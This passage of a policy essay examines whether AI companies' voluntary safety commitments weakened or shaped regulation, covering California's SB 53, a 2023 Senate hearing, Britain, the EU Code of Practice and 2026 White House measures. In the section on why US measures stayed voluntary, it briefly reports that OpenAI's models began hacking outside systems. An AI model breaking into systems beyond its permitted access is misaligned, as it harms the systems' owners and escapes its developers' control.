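SB 53 adds to voluntary practice, so a strict version of the ceiling reading, on which the law added nothing, is wrong. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state, and large ones must regularly send it summaries of the risks from models they use internally. The law protects certain employees who report dangers. It also lets the attorney general seek a penalty if a large developer breaks its own framework, which addresses part of Wiener's complaint that voluntary commitments are unenforceable.

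But the legislature let companies choose their own level of safety. According to the committee's analysis, the bill requires developers to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks but "does not prescribe any particular standards" for what they disclose. A developer can even weaken its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. Because the law punishes companies for breaking promises but not for making weak ones, it gives them a reason to promise less.

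Enforcement is also limited. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, points out that the state has no systematic way to verify compliance. The group expects enforcement to depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. It also quotes Newsom as saying that the bill "does a little, not enough".

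This law may be modest because lawmakers based its requirements on what companies were already doing. Wiener's office said that the bill codified voluntary commitments, and much of the text fits that description. Developers can meet the transparency report requirement by publishing the information in a system card, which leading companies were already producing. Frameworks may use "multiple-tiered thresholds", which resemble Anthropic's AI Safety Levels. In some respects, the law requires less than the best current practice. Developers are "encouraged, but not required" to make disclosures that match or exceed industry best practices, whereas the early version of SB 1047 would have required them to follow such practices.

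The other explanation is that the veto and political opposition determined how strict the law would be. California's legislators knew about the voluntary commitments in 2024, cited them, and passed a much stricter bill anyway. They also began with a stricter version of SB 53. One version, reproduced in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025), would have required large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2030 to check whether they were following their own safety protocols. The Assembly committee passed the bill 10 to 0 before the legislature removed that requirement.

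The committee said that the legislature had made the later changes "To address opposition concerns". Besides dropping the audits, the legislature:

- cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million;
- replaced the attorney general's power to update which developers the law covered with annual recommendations from a state department;
- limited some categories of reportable incident to those that had caused actual harm;
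- removed contractors from the whistleblower protections;
- let developers keep their risk assessments of internally used models out of public view.

After his veto, Newsom appointed experts whose report emphasized independent evaluation. The committee noted that the audits had matched that emphasis. So neither legislators' initial preferences nor the experts' advice explains why the audits were dropped.

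The 2024 letters from Congress also fit this explanation. Lofgren and Eshoo opposed SB 1047 but said they would support its whistleblower protections and its plan for a public computing cluster, and they welcomed its public reporting requirements. SB 53 included all three ideas but left out the provisions that had drawn the most opposition, such as the ban on releasing dangerous models. Whistleblower protection was not a common voluntary practice that the legislature could copy, so political acceptability better explains why it survived.

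The political explanation is stronger overall, but company practice also helped determine what the law would contain once politics required it to be light. A developer can't easily call a duty unworkable if it already performs that duty, so current practice is a convenient basis for compromise. More developers had also published frameworks by 2025 than in 2024, and the experiments by Malhotra and colleagues suggest that wider participation makes officials less willing to support strict rules. The change between the two bills may therefore owe something to both causes, but we can't separate their effects because we don't know how California's debate would have gone without the frameworks.

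It is also possible that California would have passed nothing after the veto if those frameworks had not existed. In that case, Anthropic's example helped produce a modest law. That would be a benefit, but it would also mean that the example had the most influence when legislators had given up on anything stricter.

### Agreement on regulation, disagreement on strictness

Nearly everyone in these debates could have agreed that "voluntary commitments are not enough". Newsom vetoed SB 1047 but wanted enforceable consequences for bad actors. Lofgren said she firmly supported AI governance. The California Chamber of Commerce wrote that "regulatory efforts to promote AI safety are critical" in its letter asking Newsom to reject the bill.

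The sentence would have been no more useful during the negotiations over SB 53. A senator deciding in August 2025 whether to keep the bill's independent audits could have cited it equally well for either version, because both replaced voluntary commitments with law. To defend the audits, she would have needed a company to say that publishing a framework was not enough and that someone outside the company had to check it.

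On strictness, Anthropic leaned toward a lighter law in its letters on the two bills. In 2024, it raised concerns about the "pre-harm enforcement" that remained in SB 1047. In the letter that the Assembly committee printed a year later, it praised SB 53 for choosing disclosure over the "prescriptive technical mandates that plagued last year's efforts". A lawmaker could accept both Anthropic's general warning and its specific advice and still support a law that required little more than the company already did. Anthropic's detailed proposal for mandatory outside tests, which specifies how strict the law should be, came more than eight months after Newsom signed SB 53.

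## How national governments and the EU read voluntary conduct

National officials had much the same evidence as California's legislators but drew more varied conclusions. The chair of a US Senate subcommittee took company commitments as proof that a strict law was feasible. The British government treated them as a reason it could wait to legislate. The European Union borrowed from company practice to fill in the details of a law it had already passed. In 2026 the Trump administration put voluntary commitments at the center of its AI policy, less than four months after Anthropic asked for binding tests.

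### The Senate hearing of July 2023

According to Akin Gump's *White House Partners with Industry on AI Commitments* (2023), seven companies made the first set of commitments announced by the White House: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They promised security testing, carried out partly by independent experts.

Amodei testified the following Tuesday. Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, chaired the subcommittee, and Josh Hawley of Missouri was its senior Republican. Tech Policy Press published the exchange in *Transcript* (Hendrix, 2023).

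Before any witness spoke, Blumenthal called the commitments "unspecific and unenforceable" and "only a start". But he also thanked Anthropic, OpenAI and the others, because their promises showed that "these goals are achievable" without stifling innovation. He treated the commitments as a floor for the regulation he already wanted: licensing for high-risk development, testing by objective third parties and a new agency with real enforcement power.

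Amodei then told the senators that "private action is not enough" and called for mandatory safety tests. There is little sign that this changed any senator's position. Blumenthal said the witnesses had pointed out the commitments' weaknesses in their written testimony, so Amodei's warning deserves some credit. But the other two witnesses were the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, and Russell also urged Congress to "go beyond the voluntary steps". Senator Marsha Blackburn asked Russell whether the industry was mature enough to regulate itself, and he said no.

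A detail about Anthropic's conduct had more visible influence. Near the end, Blumenthal recalled Amodei telling him about months of work with biosecurity experts to test Claude 2. Blumenthal thought Amodei had also mentioned a company that gave the same task to graduate students. Blumenthal concluded that "voluntary non-specific commitments are insufficient" and asked whether a law should set qualifications for testers. Amodei agreed that testers needed a very high level of expertise, but he was less keen on "static requirements" and did not want to criticize other companies by name.

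That reluctance was polite, but it had a drawback. The comparison persuaded Blumenthal by showing him that two companies could make the same promise and do very different work. California's legislators later justified SB 53 similarly, by pointing to developers whose reporting fell short.

Hawley's main concern was the control of the technology by a handful of companies and governments, which he called a "structural issue". He had Amodei confirm that Google had invested about $300 million for a stake of at least 10 percent, then told him, "I appreciate your commitments. I think that's great." Neither careful testing nor a warning about its limits addresses a concern about concentrated control.

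Senator Blumenthal's office left Amodei's statement that private action was not enough out of its summary of the hearing, *Blumenthal Questions Anthropic CEO & Academic Leaders*. The summary quoted the senator's closing line, "We can't depend on private industry," and quoted Amodei on misinformation, incident reporting and open-source models.

In September 2023, Senators Blumenthal and Hawley published a framework for a law that would create an independent licensing body. Congress did not enact it. Both senators had heard the warning that voluntary commitments are not enough and wanted binding rules, so something other than their views stopped the law.

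The Biden administration also presented the commitments as a first step. When eight more companies joined in September, the White House wrote in *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) that it was working with companies "now" while the administration "moves urgently on regulatory action". The following month, President Biden ordered developers of the largest models to report their safety test results to the government. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025.

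### Britain's decision to wait

Before the Bletchley summit in November 2023, the British government asked leading AI companies to publish their safety policies, and Anthropic and others did. The government published its own guide to good practice at the same time. One of its nine sections, "responsible capability scaling", closely resembled the approach of Anthropic's month-old RSP.

In a speech on October 26, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak said that the only people testing the safety of AI were the organizations developing it, that competition gave them an incentive to hurry, and that the country should not rely on them "marking their own homework". He added that many people working on AI would agree. This was almost exactly Anthropic's disclaimer. Yet Sunak's answer was "not to rush to regulate", because he doubted that anyone could write sensible laws for something they did not yet understand.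 Instead, he announced an AI Safety Institute to test the models.

As prime minister, Sunak accepted that self-regulation was inadequate but did not propose a law. Instead, he chose to have the state test models that companies agreed to hand over. The warning that voluntary commitments are not enough supports that policy just as much as it supports a statute. Amodei gave his own warning at the summit a week later, when Sunak had already announced the policy.

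The British government was more explicit in February 2024, in its response to a consultation on AI regulation. It expected every country to need legislation eventually, once the risks were better understood. For now, it would consider a law only if it wasn't confident that all the relevant companies would carry out voluntary measures effectively, and if existing legal powers couldn't deal with the risks. This comes closer than anything in the California record to the worry that voluntary conduct legitimizes self-regulation, because it made companies' good conduct an official reason to delay legislation. The government's concern with all the relevant companies also matches the finding by Malhotra and colleagues that officials respond mainly to how many companies take part. Three months later, at a summit in Seoul that Britain co-hosted, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks.

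The Labour Party won the July 2024 election after promising binding regulation for the handful of companies developing the most powerful models. It introduced no such bill in its first year in office. The *Guardian* reported in February 2025 that ministers had delayed the legislation to stay in line with the Trump administration. If that is right, company conduct helps explain Britain's first delay but not this one.

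### The EU's Code of Practice

European legislators decided to impose legal duties before they turned to company frameworks. The AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, test their models, secure them and report serious incidents. These duties are broad, so the Act also provided for a code of practice to explain how developers could meet them.

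The Act might have been much weaker. In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct" for these models, initially without sanctions. They were mainly concerned about the competitiveness of European developers and did not base their case on the RSP. The European Parliament insisted on binding duties and largely secured them.

Independent experts finished the Code in July 2025. Its safety chapter is built around a document that Anthropic would recognize, a "Safety and Security Framework" in which the developer defines tiers of risk, mostly in terms of what its models can do, and ties safeguards to them. But the drafters added several things that companies had not been doing reliably for themselves:

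- Developers send their frameworks and a safety report on each model to the EU's AI Office.
- They generally have to use independent outside evaluators, with some exceptions.
- They report serious incidents by fixed deadlines.
- They assess the risk of harmful manipulation, which Anthropic's policy did not cover at the time.

The Code also calls for a "state-of-the-art" framework, so the standard can rise when a leading developer improves its methods. The early version of SB 1047 had a similar provision.

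European officials therefore treated company practice as a minimum, at least formally. Signing the Code is voluntary, but a developer that refuses must still comply with the Act another way, and the Act allows fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover. That makes the Code different from every other voluntary instrument discussed here.

The minimum set by the Code may not be very high. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed it, and xAI signed only the safety chapter, which suggests that leading developers did not find its demands especially hard to meet. Meta refused to sign, complaining that the Code went beyond the Act. Regulators also have little reason to ask more of a company that follows a code they have endorsed, so in practice the Code could become the most they ask for.

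The European case offers little evidence that Anthropic's disclaimer works, since EU legislators had decided on binding duties for their own reasons. But it does show that a careful company's example need not weaken the law. Legislators who have already committed to regulating can use the example without becoming complacent.

### The United States in 2026

By 2026, Anthropic's warnings were clearer and better known than ever, and it had publicly proposed binding tests. The administration's main measures were voluntary, with one large exception.

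| Date in 2026 | What happened | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| June 2 | The White House issues an executive order on early government access to models | Voluntary |
| June 10 | Anthropic proposes mandatory outside tests | None, as a proposal |
| June 12 | The Commerce Department forces Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models | Compulsory |
| July 1 | The two models return | |
| September 29 | Six companies sign the White House Accord on Super Intelligence | Voluntary |
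| December 3 | The White House sets deadlines under the Accord | Voluntary |

The June order built on what companies were already doing. Anthropic and OpenAI had earlier given a federal institute access to their models. GigaLaw's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House* reports that three more developers agreed in May to let the Commerce Department evaluate early versions before release. The order called for a "voluntary framework" giving the government access to top models up to 30 days before release, and disclaimed any licensing requirement. This sequence fits the reading that voluntary conduct substitutes for regulation, because compulsion looks unnecessary when every major developer has already agreed to cooperate.

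Nobody outside can check whether officials reasoned that way, because they have kept the framework secret. In ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), dated September 9, advocates asked President Trump to publish it. The Information reported in early November that the administration was still refusing to release information about it. The order came eight days before Amodei's proposal, so it can't have been a reply to that, although he had been calling for legislation since 2023.

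Two days after Anthropic proposed letting the government block dangerous models, the Commerce Department used export controls to take two Anthropic models off the market. OpenAI later limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, published by Lawfare in October 2026, concluded that these steps amounted to licensing in practice.

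The administration did not leave everything to the companies, which complicates the worry about self-regulation. But an official who can already remove a model from the market has less need for a new law, so discretionary power can delay legislation just as voluntary commitments can. It is also a poor substitute for the narrower power Anthropic had proposed, which included protections against abuse.

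### What the companies signed in September

In the one-page Accord, the companies agreed to put in place "robust internal controls", have an "independent external auditor" assess those controls, and set up board committees to review the auditors' reports. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) noted in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that the companies were already doing some of this or had promised to. Still, the companies promised more on outside audits than SB 53 requires.

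The signatories also accepted that "Over time, it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations". A lawmaker could read this as setting a minimum, with law to follow once the steps have proved workable. But the statement refers to codifying "these steps", and it includes no date or criterion for failure that would trigger a law.

Trump called the Accord "morally binding" and told reporters, "I think I'm seeing tremendous self-policing." His AI adviser, David Sacks, wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Vice President JD Vance praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

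Amodei signed the Accord and told reporters that it was only "a start", that the technology had "very real risks" and that how to address them was "still under discussion". These statements are consistent with his earlier warnings but far weaker. Blumenthal had used nearly the same words in 2023 to argue for enforceable laws. Amodei's listeners could agree that the Accord was a start and conclude that no law was needed yet.

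Amodei's signature may have mattered more than his comments. Experiments by Malhotra and colleagues suggest that holdouts help sustain support for strict rules, and Anthropic gave up that role by signing alongside Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI's Elon Musk. But it had reasons to sign. The government had forced it to withdraw two models that summer, and a company that stayed out would probably have had less say over the standards that followed. Amodei could have signed and also said plainly that Congress should make the audits compulsory, which would have done Anthropic less harm than refusing.

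In early October, Carter (2026) reported in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* that the director of national intelligence would lead a new body, with Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent among its members. On December 3, Reuters reported that the six companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by January 31, 2027, so the companies will choose their auditors a month before anyone has to settle the standards. The deadlines make it easier to notice a broken promise, but the White House has announced no legal penalty for breaking one.

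### Why the measures are voluntary

Trump and Sacks publicly cited trust in the companies, the explanation that would support the legitimization worry, but it fits the timing badly. Basu described the Accord as Washington's response to the most alarming run of AI safety failures so far. On the day of the signing, the *New York Times* reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. An official who judged the industry by its conduct would have had less reason to trust it that week than a year earlier.

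The administration did not seem to trust Anthropic in particular, either. Two weeks before the signing, Vance said he felt "a little bit weird" about AI companies "begging the government to regulate them". IANS's *Vance questions AI firms' push for regulation* (2026) quotes him as saying that it felt like "a bit of a Trojan horse". He did not name a company or say what he thought it would gain. This is the clearest case on record of a senior official hearing the disclaimer and discounting it. He seems to have suspected that the companies wanted rules for their own advantage, a possibility Denicolò's model allows. That suspicion is a reason to discount their advice, but Vance's remark suggests that it made him warier of regulation itself.

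Competition with China is a more convincing motive. Trump portrayed the AI race as having a winner, a loser and no "second place", and Vance cited China when reporters asked him about a pause. This explains why the administration refused to slow the companies down, but not why the Accord's own steps are voluntary, since a company that has already agreed to hire an auditor would lose little speed if the law required one.

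Deadlock in Congress probably doesn't explain why the administration accepted voluntary promises, even though the White House can't pass a statute alone and two determined senators, Blumenthal and Hawley, failed to get their framework passed. Vance did say that Congress and the administration should ideally agree on any regulatory regime so that it would last. But officials who were settling for promises because Congress was stuck would presumably have said so and asked for a law. On the day of the Accord, Trump said of AI, "We can't stifle it, and we're leading by a lot."

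Most of the record fits a general White House opposition to regulation. AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026) summarizes a plan, public by July, that would override state AI laws and create no new regulatory bodies. The trade publication MeriTalk noted that a declaration from a February summit in New Delhi stressed "industry-led voluntary measures", in line with the administration's positions. Both came well before the Accord. In October, the Associated Press' *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump’s calls* (2026) summarized the White House's stance on regulating AI as "don't do it". The export-control action looks like an exception, though an administration that dislikes general rules can still enjoy using its discretion.

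A comparison between 2023 and 2026 supports the same conclusion. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI made voluntary commitments at the White House in both years. Biden followed the first set with mandatory reporting, while Trump celebrated the second as self-policing. The presidents' views of regulation differed much more than the companies' promises did. The comparison is rough because many more developers had safety frameworks by 2026, which could also have made officials less interested in a law.

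### Evidence that good conduct mattered

These explanations can all be partly true, and company conduct could have mattered alongside the others. Four kinds of evidence would help show that it did.

| Evidence | What exists |
|---|---|
| Officials dropped a binding rule and recorded that voluntary action had made it unnecessary | Nothing public in the United States; Britain's 2024 conditions for legislating come closest |
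| Officials cited specific good conduct when they declined to regulate | General praise from Trump and Sacks, with few specifics |
| The government left careful companies alone and compelled careless ones | In June 2026 it compelled Anthropic |
| Support for a law fell after the companies signed the Accord | No published measurement |

The last kind may be the most important. Rugaber and colleagues reported that the September meeting was meant to address Americans' fears about AI. The administration already opposed regulation without any persuasion from Anthropic, but it needed something to show a worried public, and the six signatures provided it. The companies' conduct could then have weakened demand for law among voters and members of Congress, even if it changed no minds in the White House.

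Pollsters could have tested this by asking people about mandatory audits shortly before and after September 29. They could have told a random half of the later group about the Accord, and told some of that half that one signatory, Anthropic, had asked in June for binding tests. Most news readers would not have learned of that request from what Amodei said on September 29.
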